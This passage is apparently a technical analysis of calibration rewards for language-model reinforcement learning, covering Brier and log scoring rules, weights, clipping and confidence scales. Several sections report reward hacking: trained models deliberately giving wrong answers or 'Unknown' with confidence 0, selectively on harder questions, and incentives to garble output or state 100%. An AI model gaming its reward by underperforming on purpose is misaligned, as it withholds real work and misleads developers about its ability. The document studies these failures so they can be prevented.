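The usual remedy is to pay 1 for a correct answer and to add the Brier or log reward multiplied by the *calibration weight* k. For the Brier reward,

$$f(q) = 1 - k(1-q)^2, \qquad g(q) = -kq^2,$$
$$V(p) = p - k\,p(1-p), \qquad V'(p) = 1 - k + 2kp.$$

RLCR uses a weight of k = 1, which gives V(p) = p², and this rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the weight is above 1, V(p) falls at first, reaches its minimum at p = (k − 1)/(2k), and returns to 0 at the break-even point, p = 1 − 1/k. At k = 2, the minimum is at 0.25 and the break-even point is at 0.5, so a model that expects to be right 40% of the time earns more reward by giving up.

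For the log reward,

$$f(q) = 1 + k\ln q, \qquad g(q) = k\ln(1-q),$$
$$V(p) = p - k\,H(p), \qquad V'(p) = 1 + k\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p = 0.5. The logarithm in V′ tends to minus infinity as p approaches 0, so V falls at first for every positive k. At k = 1 the turning point is 1/(1 + e), or about 0.269, and the break-even point is about 0.648. A model that is right six times in ten should, by this reward, stop trying.

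The next table gives V(p) for several combinations. A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 always gets a reward of 0, so a negative entry means that giving up is rewarded more than an honest attempt.

| True p | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Log, k = 1 | Log, k = 0.188 | Brier-log hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.225 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | −0.120 | −0.311 | 0.185 | 0.050 |
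| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | −0.193 | 0.369 | 0.153 |
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.280 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.720 | 0.575 | 0.839 | 0.670 |

The weight of 0.188 is 1/ln 202, which Tan and colleagues chose to suit their confidence scale. Their models write an integer from 0 to 100, and a script converts it to a value between 1/202 and 201/202. For the log reward to be safe, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the scale allows. If that lowest value is c, the condition is

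$$k \le \frac{1}{\ln\frac{1-c}{c}}.$$

With a floor of 0.01, the largest safe weight is about 0.22. Clipping the confidence, which the next section covers, creates such a floor. Even without a floor, a small weight nearly removes the problem. At k = 0.1, giving up yields a higher expected reward only on questions where the model has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

This limit on the weight changes how the two rules compare. At equal weights, the log reward has much greater curvature than the Brier reward, but the Brier reward can safely have a weight of 1 and the log reward on this scale only 0.188. At those weights, the curvature at q = 0.5 is 0.75 for the log reward and 2 for the Brier reward. The log reward has the greater curvature only when q is above 0.89 or below 0.11, and its curvature reaches 19 at q = 0.99. A developer who makes the log reward safe by lowering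 its weight therefore gets a stronger push towards accuracy than the Brier reward gives near 0 and 1, and a weaker one across the middle.

The Brier reward is safe at k = 1, but not at any larger k. At k = 1 the slope V′ = 2p is the sum of 1 from the correctness reward and 2p − 1 from the Brier term, which is negative below p = 0.5. On a question the model answers correctly one time in ten, the Brier term cancels 80% of the incentive to improve, leaving a slope of 0.2. At k = 0.5 the slope would be 0.6. Above p = 0.5 the Brier term adds to the incentive, because raising p also makes the outcome more predictable.

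*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight below 1, although for another purpose. It trains a model to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences, so with three answers each squared error has a weight of one third. If the confidences are honest, the expected reward per answer then rises with the answer's probability of being correct, with a slope of at least two thirds. Adding the calibration term barely changed accuracy. The first answer in the set was correct 42% of the time without the term and 43% with it on a medical diagnosis dataset, and 49% without it and 48% with it on programming problems.

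### The general condition

Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR's reward has both properties a developer wants. For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of success, and among answers with accurate confidence, it is highest for the one most likely to be right. They extend this to a correctness reward of any size λ combined with any proper loss S(q, a), provided that

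$$S(q,1) - S(q,0) \le \lambda \quad\text{for every } q.$$

The left side is the loss for a right answer minus the loss for a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f = λ − S(q,1) and g = −S(q,0), the condition is again f ≥ g. The printed proof contains sign errors, but the condition is correct. For the Brier loss, the left side is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the log loss, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0.

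Damani's team summarises this as a requirement that the scoring rule be bounded, which is stricter than necessary. The Brier-log hybrid has an unbounded penalty for confident errors, yet its gap f − g is −ln(1 − q), which is never negative. The log reward fails because its penalty for correct answers grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 0. A developer can therefore penalise confident mistakes severely without encouraging deliberate errors.

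Tan and colleagues turn the condition into a complete test, their Theorem 1. In the notation used here, a smooth reward pair never makes a deliberate error profitable if and only if it meets three requirements:

- f and g come from the same curvature, so that f′(q) = (1 − q)C(q) and g′(q) = −qC(q);
- C(q) is never negative;
- f is at least as large as g at the bottom of the confidence scale.

If C is positive everywhere, truthful confidence is also the only optimum, and every increase in p strictly raises the expected reward. The correctness reward alone meets the three requirements with C = 0. Tan and colleagues also prove that a safe reward stays safe when you multiply f and g by the same positive number or add the same constant to both. Only the ratio between the two terms matters, so a reward of 2 for a correct answer would permit a Brier weight of 2.

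Developers who want a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong can use the same mechanism deliberately. Tan and colleagues show how to start from a safe reward and move the turning point to a chosen value t by subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. They describe t as the confidence below which abstaining is better. If an abstention counts as a wrong answer, though, the model should decline up to the break-even point, which is higher. Applied to RLCR's reward, their construction gives V(p) = (p − t)². Declining with q = 0 earns t², which is more than an honest attempt earns until p reaches 2t. A developer who wants the model to decline when p is below 0.3 should therefore set t to 0.15.

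Rewarding abstention directly is simpler, but it doesn't train the model to state a numerical confidence. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then told the model never to abstain, it answered 62.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but its ECE was 0.31.

### A task that tempts the model to give up

To test whether a model would follow the incentive, Damani and colleagues built a task with high unavoidable uncertainty. A hidden probability distribution covers five options, or "arms". The model sees between zero and five random draws, then must predict the next one and state its confidence. The prompt allows the model to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it is really unsure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 such problems, once with a reward of correctness plus the Brier score and once with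 correctness plus the log score, both at weight 1.

The Brier-trained model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. The log-trained model quickly learned to answer −1 with confidence 0 on nearly every problem. Its accuracy was 0%, and its ECE and mean squared error were both 0.00.

A calculation suggests that both models found nearly the best policy for their reward. It assumes that all distributions over the five arms are equally likely. The most informative evidence a prompt can contain is five identical draws, after which the same arm has a 6/10 chance of coming up again. That is below the log reward's break-even point of 0.648, so giving up is the best choice on every problem under that reward. Under the same assumption, a predictor that always picks the most frequent arm is right about 33% of the time, close to the Brier-trained model's accuracy.

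The experiment shows that a model will take an offered exit when the reward favours it. But the prompt describes the exit, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would discover one on ordinary questions. The same team saw no hacking when they trained on question answering with the log reward at weight 1. They suspect that whether hacking emerges depends on the data and the size of the model.

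### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Tan and colleagues did find hacking on ordinary questions. Their main experiments train Qwen 2.5 Instruct (3B) with Dr GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. Their datasets include BigMath and DeepMath-103K, which are collections of mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified, which randomly removes two of the texts supplied with each HotpotQA question, making the question harder whenever a removed text was relevant. They also trained Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath and HotpotQA-Modified, and Gemma 4 (E2B) on HotpotQA-Modified. For Gemma they used DAPO, another GRPO variant, because it was more stable. They report that the results for these additional models largely agree with the theory.

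Except for the two bare scoring rules, every reward is 1 for a right answer with full confidence and 0 for a wrong answer with zero confidence, so these rewards share a scale. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions, in that order. Tan and colleagues list only hard questions for the unmodified HotpotQA.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
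|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Log reward alone | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Brier reward alone | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Correctness + log, k = 1 | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
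| Correctness + log, k = 0.188 | 95.0 / 74.3 / 31.4 | 53.3 / 40.6 / 42.6 | 62.7 / 42.0 / 20.9 | 65.4 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 95.1 / 74.6 / 31.7 | 33.1 / 22.6 / 29.2 | 61.1 / 40.0 / 19.2 | 64.4 |

Results on HotpotQA-Modified match the theory's prediction. Compared with correctness-only training, Brier at weight 2 lost the model 16% of its correct answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. With log at weight 1, which has a higher break-even point, the losses were 68%, 85% and 90%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model chooses harder problems to answer incorrectly. They note that this selective hacking can be hard to detect if overall accuracy still rises during training. Late in training, their model gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

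The size of the losses fits the theory less well. On hard BigMath questions the model was right only about a third of the time, so many of them should have fallen below the break-even points of 0.5 and 0.648. Yet training with Brier at weight 2 barely reduced the number of correct answers there, and log at weight 1 reduced it by 15%. On DeepMath, both rewards drove accuracy to zero even on easy questions, some of which the model could presumably solve reliably enough for an honest attempt to earn the higher reward. How far a model follows the incentive described by the break-even points also depends on what it samples during training, and Tan and colleagues leave exactly when hacking occurs to future work.

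Lowering the log score's weight to 0.188 removed the problem on every dataset. The same scoring rule therefore produced either a total collapse or no measurable loss, depending only on its weight. On DeepMath, the lower weight gave the highest accuracies of any reward tested, although the margin over correctness-only training was at most 1.2 points.

### The safe reward that lost accuracy

The Brier-log hybrid meets the condition in Theorem 1, but it made the model much less accurate on DeepMath. The model scored 33.1% on easy questions, compared with 51.1% when the reward was correctness plus Brier at weight 1. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training, which is true of every combination in their results except the hybrid.

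One possible explanation is that the theorem compares honest reports, while a model at the start of training is usually overconfident. Suppose it states the top value of the scale after every answer. Giving up with q = 0 earns 0 under both rewards. With correctness plus Brier at weight 1, a right answer earns about 1 and a wrong one about −1, so trying has a higher expected reward than giving up once p exceeds 0.5. Under the hybrid, a wrong answer earns −4.31, so p must exceed 0.81. At p = 0.4, the overconfident model averages about −0.2 per attempt under the Brier combination and −2.2 under the hybrid.

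The model could avoid these losses by lowering its confidence and still trying. But at q = 0 both rewards are zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model that has lowered its confidence that far earns as much from "Unknown" as from a full solution. Correct answers earn a reward again only when its confidence rises. The same overconfidence would add to the pressure in the runs that collapsed on DeepMath, where the corresponding thresholds are 0.67 for Brier at weight 2 and 0.84 for log at weight 1.

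The hybrid also gives less extra reward for a right answer on questions of medium difficulty. At q = 0.4, a right answer scores 0.51 more than a wrong one under the hybrid and 0.80 more under the Brier combination, so a model trained with the hybrid may simply have learned less mathematics.

The accuracies on DeepMath fit both explanations. The next table lists them alongside the penalty for a wrong answer at the top of the confidence scale and the extra reward for a right answer at q = 0.4, both calculated from the reward formulas. It includes the overconfidence and underconfidence families from the previous section.

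| Reward | Charge for an error at top confidence | Extra pay for a right answer at q = 0.4 | DeepMath accuracy, easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 1.00 | 53.1 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.17 | 1.01 | 52.6 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 53.2 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 52.1 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 51.1 |
| Correctness + log, k = 0.188 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 53.3 |
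| Underconfidence-1 | 1.24 | 0.73 | 51.9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1.66 | 0.65 | 49.5 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 4.31 | 0.51 | 33.1 |

The two reward functions with the largest penalties and the smallest bonuses had the lowest accuracies. The accuracies of the other seven differed only slightly and followed no clear order.

Neither explanation accounts for the result on HotpotQA-Modified, where the hybrid lost only one or two points even though the hard questions had much lower success rates. The loss on DeepMath also doesn't look like the selective hacking seen elsewhere. Compared with the Brier combination, the model gave 35% fewer correct answers on easy questions, 40% fewer on medium ones and 27% fewer on hard ones. The cause remains uncertain because only one dataset was affected. A developer could test the role of overconfidence by first calibrating the model with its answers held fixed,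 then training the whole response with the hybrid.

### Training only the confidence tokens

Holding the answers fixed also removes the incentive to hack. If the model states its confidence after the answer and the scoring rule trains only the confidence tokens, those tokens cannot change p, so the model does best by stating p accurately. This works for both the log and Brier rewards at any weight, because no correctness reward has to outweigh the scoring rule. This is why Bani-Harouni and colleagues could use a log reward without also rewarding correctness.

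Damani and colleagues tested the idea with the Brier reward, starting from the same correctness-trained model that had collapsed when the reward applied to its whole response. This time they masked the reasoning and the answer, so that the reward trained only the confidence and the passage analysing the answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed almost the same, at 62.0%, and ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08.

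Masking protects the answer tokens from direct training, but the answers can still drift because all tokens share the same parameters. In this run they drifted by about one percentage point. The larger weakness was that the masked model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although the model had learned roughly how often it was right overall. Its AUROC was 0.53, only slightly better than chance, compared with 0.69 for RLCR at almost the same accuracy (62.1%).

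Damani and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The correctness-trained model may be a poor starting point because its earlier training had narrowed its range of outputs. Learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may also reinforce each other. This comparison does not isolate either explanation, because RLCR started from the base model and the masked run did not. A run that started from the base model, with the correctness reward on the answer tokens and the scoring rule on the confidence tokens, would show whether the masking itself is harmful.

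Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the gradients for accuracy and calibration fundamentally conflict, and they propose a method, DCPO, that separates the two objectives. In their experiments on mathematics and programming, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

That claim is compatible with the proof that RLCR's reward favours accuracy and calibration together, because the proof concerns the best possible policy, and the two goals can still conflict during training. For example, the Brier term contributes 2p − 1 to the slope, which discourages better answers whenever p is below 0.5, even though the total incentive stays positive.

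According to Tan and colleagues, DCPO's confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. This is not a proper scoring rule, so a better scoring rule does not explain DCPO's advantage. Smoothing reduces the harm from using an improper rule, because when the smoothed accuracy is close to p, the best report is also close to p.

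## Clipping, smoothing and the confidence scale

A model that writes its confidence as text can write exactly 0 or 1, and if the outcome goes the other way, the log reward is minus infinity. One such rollout can ruin a whole update. In a GRPO group, it makes the mean reward minus infinity, so its own advantage is undefined and every other rollout's advantage is infinite. Overconfident models often state 1, so this would happen early in training. Anyone who trains with a log reward therefore has to alter the confidence, the reward or the outcome, and the choice affects whether stating p is still the best policy.

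### Clipping the confidence

The usual remedy is to clip the confidence to between c and 1 − c before scoring. With c = 0.01, the lowest possible reward is ln 0.01 ≈ −4.61, and with c = 0.001 it is about −6.91.

If the true probability p lies between c and 1 − c, the expected reward is still highest only when the reported confidence q equals p. Reports beyond either limit get the same reward as a report at that limit. With c = 0.01, reports of 0.99, 0.995 and 1 all get the same reward, so a model that is right 99% of the time loses no reward by stating 100%. The clipped rule is therefore strictly proper within the limits but only weakly proper outside them.

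If a model was trained with clipping at c = 0.01, users should read its "100%" as "at least 99%", or the developer can show them the clipped number instead. The limit also has to suit the application, because clipping at 0.01 removes the distinction between 0.99 and 0.999 that is a main reason to choose the log rule.

Tan and colleagues compare clipping to the "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill about tests in which students state probabilities. The paper calls a scoring system admissible when students maximise their expected score if and only if they report their honest degrees of belief. A clipped log score meets that standard only for beliefs inside the clipping limits.

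### Why a reward floor is worse

A developer can instead set a reward floor, which means leaving q unchanged, computing the log reward, and raising any value below the floor to the floor. This also limits the worst penalty, but the reward is no longer proper.

Take a floor of −2.3, which is almost exactly ln 0.1. It applies to wrong answers stated at 0.9 or more. Above 0.9, a higher confidence no longer loses anything on a wrong answer but still gains on a right one, so the best report in that range is always 1. Stating 1 earns 0 for a right answer and −2.3 for a wrong one, which averages

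$$-2.3\,(1-p).$$

When p is below 0.9, the floor doesn't affect an honest report, which averages −H(p), where H is the entropy from the previous section. Stating 100% averages −2.3(1 − p), so it earns more whenever H(p) > 2.3(1 − p). For a floor of −4.6, about ln 0.01, the condition is H(p) > 4.6(1 − p).

| Floor | True p | Average reward for stating p | Average reward for stating 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
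| −2.3 | 0.75 | −0.562 | −0.575 |
| −2.3 | 0.77 | −0.539 | −0.529 |
| −2.3 | 0.80 | −0.500 | −0.460 |
| −4.6 | 0.97 | −0.135 | −0.138 |
| −4.6 | 0.98 | −0.098 | −0.092 |

When the logarithmic score has a floor of −2.3, reporting the true probability p and reporting 1 earn the same expected reward at p ≈ 0.761. With a floor of −4.6, this happens at p ≈ 0.973. Above these values, the model does best to report 1. By symmetry, it does best to report 0 when p is below 0.239 with the first floor or 0.027 with the second.

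A floor of −4.6 on the log score changes the reward only for errors stated with confidence above 0.99, but even a model that is right 97.5% of the time gets a higher expected reward by stating 100% than by stating 97.5%.

Clipping the confidence to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 gives the same worst reward, −2.30, without this problem. A right answer stated at 1 earns ln 0.9 = −0.105 under clipping, compared with 0 under the floor. At p = 0.8, this lowers the average reward for stating 1 from −0.460 to −0.545. Honestly stating 0.8 averages −0.500 under both rules, so it earns more than stating 1 under clipping but less under the floor.

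The Brier-log hybrid has the same weakness. If the reward for wrong answers has a floor of −2.3, stating 100% gives a higher expected reward than honestly stating p once p exceeds 0.90. A developer may also impose a floor by accident, because training code sometimes clips every reward to a fixed range before computing advantages. That setting is worth checking before any run with a scoring rule.

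### Squeezing the report and smoothing the outcome

Instead of cutting off the ends of the scale, a developer can squeeze the whole scale into a narrower range, scoring

$$q' = c + (1-2c)\,q$$

in place of q. A report of 0 then counts as c, a report of 1 counts as 1 − c, and all the reports between them stay distinct. The log reward is highest when q′ = p, so the best report is

$$q = \frac{p-c}{1-2c}$$

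for p between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.01 and p = 0.9 that is 0.908. The model learns to exaggerate slightly, moving away from 0.5, and from p = 0.99 upwards it should write 1. The error is easy to undo: q′ is the calibrated number, so the developer can apply the same squeeze to the model's reports in deployment.

Label smoothing changes the outcome instead. The developer scores a right answer as if it were right with probability 1 − s, and a wrong answer as if it were right with probability s. Writing the smoothed outcome as a′, the log reward becomes

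$$a'\ln q + (1-a')\ln(1-q).$$

The best report is the average of a′, which is s + (1 − 2s)p. With s = 0.01 and p = 0.9, this is 0.892, so smoothing pulls reports towards 0.5.

In supervised training, smoothing keeps a classifier from being pushed toward a probability of exactly 1. A model that states its confidence as text can still write "1", so a developer who smooths the outcome must also clip. Smoothing makes the problem worse, because the logarithmic score of a right answer stated at 1 then includes the term s ln 0, which is minus infinity.

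Grader errors shift the best report in the same way under both the logarithmic and Brier scores. If a grader reverses its verdict at random on 5% of answers, it marks a share 0.05 + 0.9p as correct, where p is the share that is actually correct. A model that is always right therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.95.

Squeezing and smoothing shift the best report in opposite directions, and the shifts cancel when c = s. The best report then satisfies c + (1 − 2c)q = c + (1 − 2c)p, so q = p. The combined rule is strictly proper over the whole scale, including the ends, and finite everywhere. The next table compares the repairs, using 0.01 for c and s and −4.6 for the floor.

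| Change to the log reward | Reward for an error stated at 1 | Best report, p = 0.9 | Best report, p = 0.98 | Best report, p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the confidence | −4.61 | 0.9 | 0.98 | anything from 0.99 to 1 |
| Floor the reward | −4.60 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Squeeze the report | −4.61 | 0.908 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Smooth the outcome | minus infinity | 0.892 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| Squeeze and smooth | −4.56 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

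Clipping is simpler than combining squeezing with smoothing, and it is good enough if nobody needs to distinguish between confidence values beyond the limit. The reward floor has no advantage over either method.

### The scale the model writes on

Most prompts have the model choose its confidence from a fixed list of numbers. Tan and colleagues prove that if a proper scoring rule's reward rises with confidence for right answers and falls with confidence for wrong ones, the best choice is one of the two listed values on either side of p. It need not be the nearer one. On a coarse scale, the clipping limit can determine which of the two is better.

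Rewarding Doubt, by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, is a good example of this. It presents confidence as a bet, in which a higher number wins more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. The model gives an integer from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10, clipped with c = 0.001 and scored with the log reward. The reward is then normalised to between −1 and 1. If that step is linear, as it must be to leave the best report unchanged, it multiplies the log reward by 2/ln 999, or about 0.29, and adds a constant. This gives the following rewards.

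| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Raising the stated confidence from 9 to 10 gains 0.03 if the answer is right and loses 1.33, two-thirds of the reward range, if it is wrong. This increases the expected reward only when the probability of being right, p, exceeds 0.978, so a model that is right 97% of the time should write 9.

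Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that clipping makes the model unable to distinguish confidences beyond the limit, and argue that the effect is negligible when the limit is small enough. Clipping removes no distinctions on their scale, which has no values between 9 and 10, but the limit changes the probability of being correct, p, at which the model should switch from 9 to 10. This threshold is 0.960 with c = 0.01, 0.978 with c = 0.001, and 0.985 with c = 0.0001. Under the Brier reward, which needs no limit, it is the midpoint, 0.95.

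An 11-point scale also loses much of the log rule's benefit. The rule's curvature is greatest near 0 and 1, so finer steps would help most there. Rounding loses an honest model up to 0.048 of log reward when its confidence falls between 9 and 10, compared with 0.005 between 5 and 6.

The published formula for the clipped reward has an error. For wrong answers, it takes the logarithm of the smaller of 1 − q and 1 − c, which is still ln 0 at q = 1. The text around the formula describes clipping at both ends, which requires the larger of 1 − q and c.

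On the 0-to-100 scale of Tan and colleagues, the integer n counts as

$$\frac{n+0.5}{101}.$$

This divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 101 equal bins and represents each by its midpoint, which is the squeeze described above with c = 1/202. Here the distortion is smaller than the rounding. For p = 0.9 the ideal n is 90.4, and the shift never exceeds half a point. The model should switch from 99 to 100 at p ≈ 0.991.

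A model that writes decimals freely, as in RLCR, can state 0.9999, and the clipping limit then determines how much of that precision affects the reward. With a finer scale, the log rule can train the model to separate confidence levels near 1, but only if the training set is large enough to distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%, which is ten errors versus one among a thousand answers of one kind.

### The clipping limit sets the largest safe weight

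When the reward trains the answer as well as the confidence, the clipping limit also restricts how much weight the log reward can have. As the previous section showed, the largest weight that does not encourage confidence reward hacking is k = 1/ln((1 − c)/c), where c is the lowest confidence that can reach the formula. Clipping sets c, so a lower limit requires a smaller weight.

| Clipping limit c | Largest safe weight k | Curvature at q = 0.5 | Curvature at q = 1 − c | More curvature than Brier at weight 1 when q is above |
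|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 1.36 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 22 | 0.88 |
| 1/202 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 38 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 145 | 0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 1,086 | 0.94 |

The values in the last column have symmetric counterparts near 0. Lowering the limit allows finer distinctions near certainty but weakens the incentive across the rest of the scale.

These weights largely remove the log rule's severity. A wrong answer stated at the upper confidence limit loses k ln(1/c), which is about 1 whatever the limit, the same as the largest Brier penalty. With c = 0.001, a wrong answer loses 0.33 at q = 0.9, 0.67 at 0.99 and 1.00 at 0.999. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.81, 0.98 and 1.00, so the Brier reward penalizes an error more at most levels of confidence. The log penalty still grows by the same amount with each additional nine in q.

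Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, build the link between limit and weight into a single formula. (This is a different group from the one behind BAS.) After clipping q to lie between c and 1 − c, they pay

$$\frac{\ln(q/c)}{\ln\frac{1-c}{c}}\ \text{ for a right answer},\qquad \frac{\ln\frac{1-q}{1-c}}{\ln\frac{1-c}{c}}\ \text{ for a wrong one}.$$

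Separating the logarithms shows that this is a correctness reward plus the log reward at the largest safe weight. With k = 1/ln((1 − c)/c), a right answer earns 1 + k ln q and a wrong one earns k ln(1 − q), plus the same small constant, −k ln(1 − c), in both cases. A right answer therefore earns 1 at the top of the scale and 0 at the bottom, while a wrong one earns −1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. RLCR's reward has the same four values.

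Wu, Liu and colleagues derive the formula by averaging over users with different thresholds t for accepting an answer. A user gains 1 from using a right answer, loses 1 from using a wrong one, and gets 2t − 1 for not using the answer. If every threshold is equally common, the average is 2qa − q², which equals RLCR's reward. If thresholds near 0 and 1 are much more common, with a density proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) between c and 1 − c, the average is the logarithmic formula.

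In the earlier calculation, equal weights on the thresholds produced the Brier-log hybrid, and a strict user's loss from an error had no limit. Here all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, which reduces the influence of strict users. The scoring rule that results from uniform weights therefore depends on the payoffs.

The derivation replaces a hand-tuned balance between accuracy and calibration with an assumption about users. This is clearer, but c is still a free choice, and it now determines the weight as well as the range.

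Developers who set k and c separately have to change them together. Suppose someone sets k = 0.22 for c = 0.01 and later lowers c to 0.001 to allow finer distinctions. Giving up now earns more than an honest attempt on questions where p is below about 0.027. The model may never learn to exploit such a small loophole, but the loophole is much larger at k = 1. Closing it by clipping alone would require limiting confidence to the range from 0.27 to 0.73, which would make the reported values much less informative.

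The constraint does not apply if a developer trains only the confidence tokens or uses the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid contains ln(1 − q) but not ln q, so it needs a clipping limit only at the top of the scale.

### Confidences the script cannot read

The script must still assign a reward when a response's confidence is missing or in the wrong format. Returning 0, a natural default in code, is a mistake when the reward is a scoring rule alone, because the Brier and log rewards are at most 0 and leaving out the number would earn the highest possible score. Under RLCR's combined reward, an honest attempt never averages less than 0, but an overconfident model that often scores −1 would still earn more by giving an unreadable number.

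A safe reward for badly formatted output is one no higher than the lowest value the formula can produce. For RLCR that value is −1. A log reward has no lowest value unless it is clipped. Bani-Harouni and colleagues give badly formatted output −3, well below the −1 that their normalised reward gives the worst readable response.

They also train a version in which the model lists several answers to one question, with a confidence for each. For this version, they multiply the reward by 5 to increase its spread. This does not change which confidence is best to report, but the worst readable response now earns −5. They don't say whether they also multiply the format penalty. If it stays at −3, a model that always states 10 would gain by garbling its output whenever p is below 0.2. It would gain far more by lowering its confidence, since even a wrong answer stated at 9 earns about 1.7 on this scale.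 A developer can remove the incentive to garble output by applying the format penalty after all scaling.

Format failures also distort training results. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the rewards ranked as expected on calibration bias except when they trained Qwen 3 on DeepMath. They attribute the exception to frequent invalid formatting, which affected accuracy and therefore the measured calibration.

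### Why the Brier reward needs no repair

The Brier reward is finite and strictly proper for every confidence from 0 to 1, so Damani and colleagues can use it in RLCR without a clipping limit. The uniform version of the formula by Wu, Liu and colleagues has no clipping limit either. This also means there is no limit to coordinate with the weight. Clipping the confidence to between 0.01 and 0.99 would be unnecessary but do little harm, since the squared error between 0.99 and 1 is only 0.0001.

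The script still has to check that the confidence q lies between 0 and 1, because the Brier reward is bounded only in that range. A model that writes 85 where the prompt asked for 0.85 would earn −(85 − 1)² = −7,056 for a right answer. The script should treat such a number as unreadable or, if the intention is clear, convert it to 0.85.

A reward floor also damages the Brier rule. If the developer raises the worst reward from −1 to −0.5, reporting 100% earns more on average than reporting p whenever p is above 0.5. Clipping RLCR's total reward to the range from 0 to 1 is worse, because every wrong answer then earns 0 regardless of confidence, so the best report is 100% for any p above 0.

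## The learning signal when confidence is near zero or one

When q is near 0 or 1, the slope of the expected log reward, (p − q)/(q(1 − q)), can grow without limit, while the Brier slope, 2(p − q), never exceeds 2. Whether the log reward therefore corrects extreme confidence far faster depends on how the model produces q. If a network computes q as a numerical output, the optimiser can differentiate the score. But a language model trained by reinforcement learning usually writes q as text, and then the optimiser never differentiates the score.

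### What a sigmoid does to the two slopes

Suppose the true success probability is 0.9 and the confidence q is 0.99. The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is −0.18 for the Brier reward and −9.09 for the log reward. If an optimiser could adjust q directly, its correction would be about 50 times larger under the log reward.

A network that outputs a probability normally computes an unrestricted number z first and converts it with the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts z, and q changes with z at the rate q(1 − q). Multiplying the slopes by this rate gives

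$$\frac{dE}{dz} = 2(p-q)\,q(1-q)\ \text{ for Brier}, \qquad \frac{dE}{dz} = p-q\ \text{ for log}.$$

When a model's confidence q is the sigmoid of a logit, q changes with the logit at the rate q(1 − q), which cancels the denominator in the slope of the log score. The log signal is then p − q, where p is the true probability of being correct, and its magnitude never exceeds 1. The Brier signal is 2(p − q)q(1 − q), which almost vanishes when q is near zero or one. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.99, the Brier signal is −0.0018 and the log signal is −0.09, about 50 times as large. This is the same ratio as between the slopes with respect to q.

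When an answer is wrong, the gradient that lowers the logit z has size 2q²(1 − q) under the Brier score and q under the log score, where q is the stated confidence. The Brier gradient peaks at about 0.30, when q is two-thirds, and falls to 0.002 at q = 0.999. A sigmoid confidence output trained with the Brier score therefore changes very little in response to its most confident errors. For the Brier-log hybrid, the expected signal is q(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is close to the expected log signal, p − q, when q is near 1, and fades as q approaches 0.

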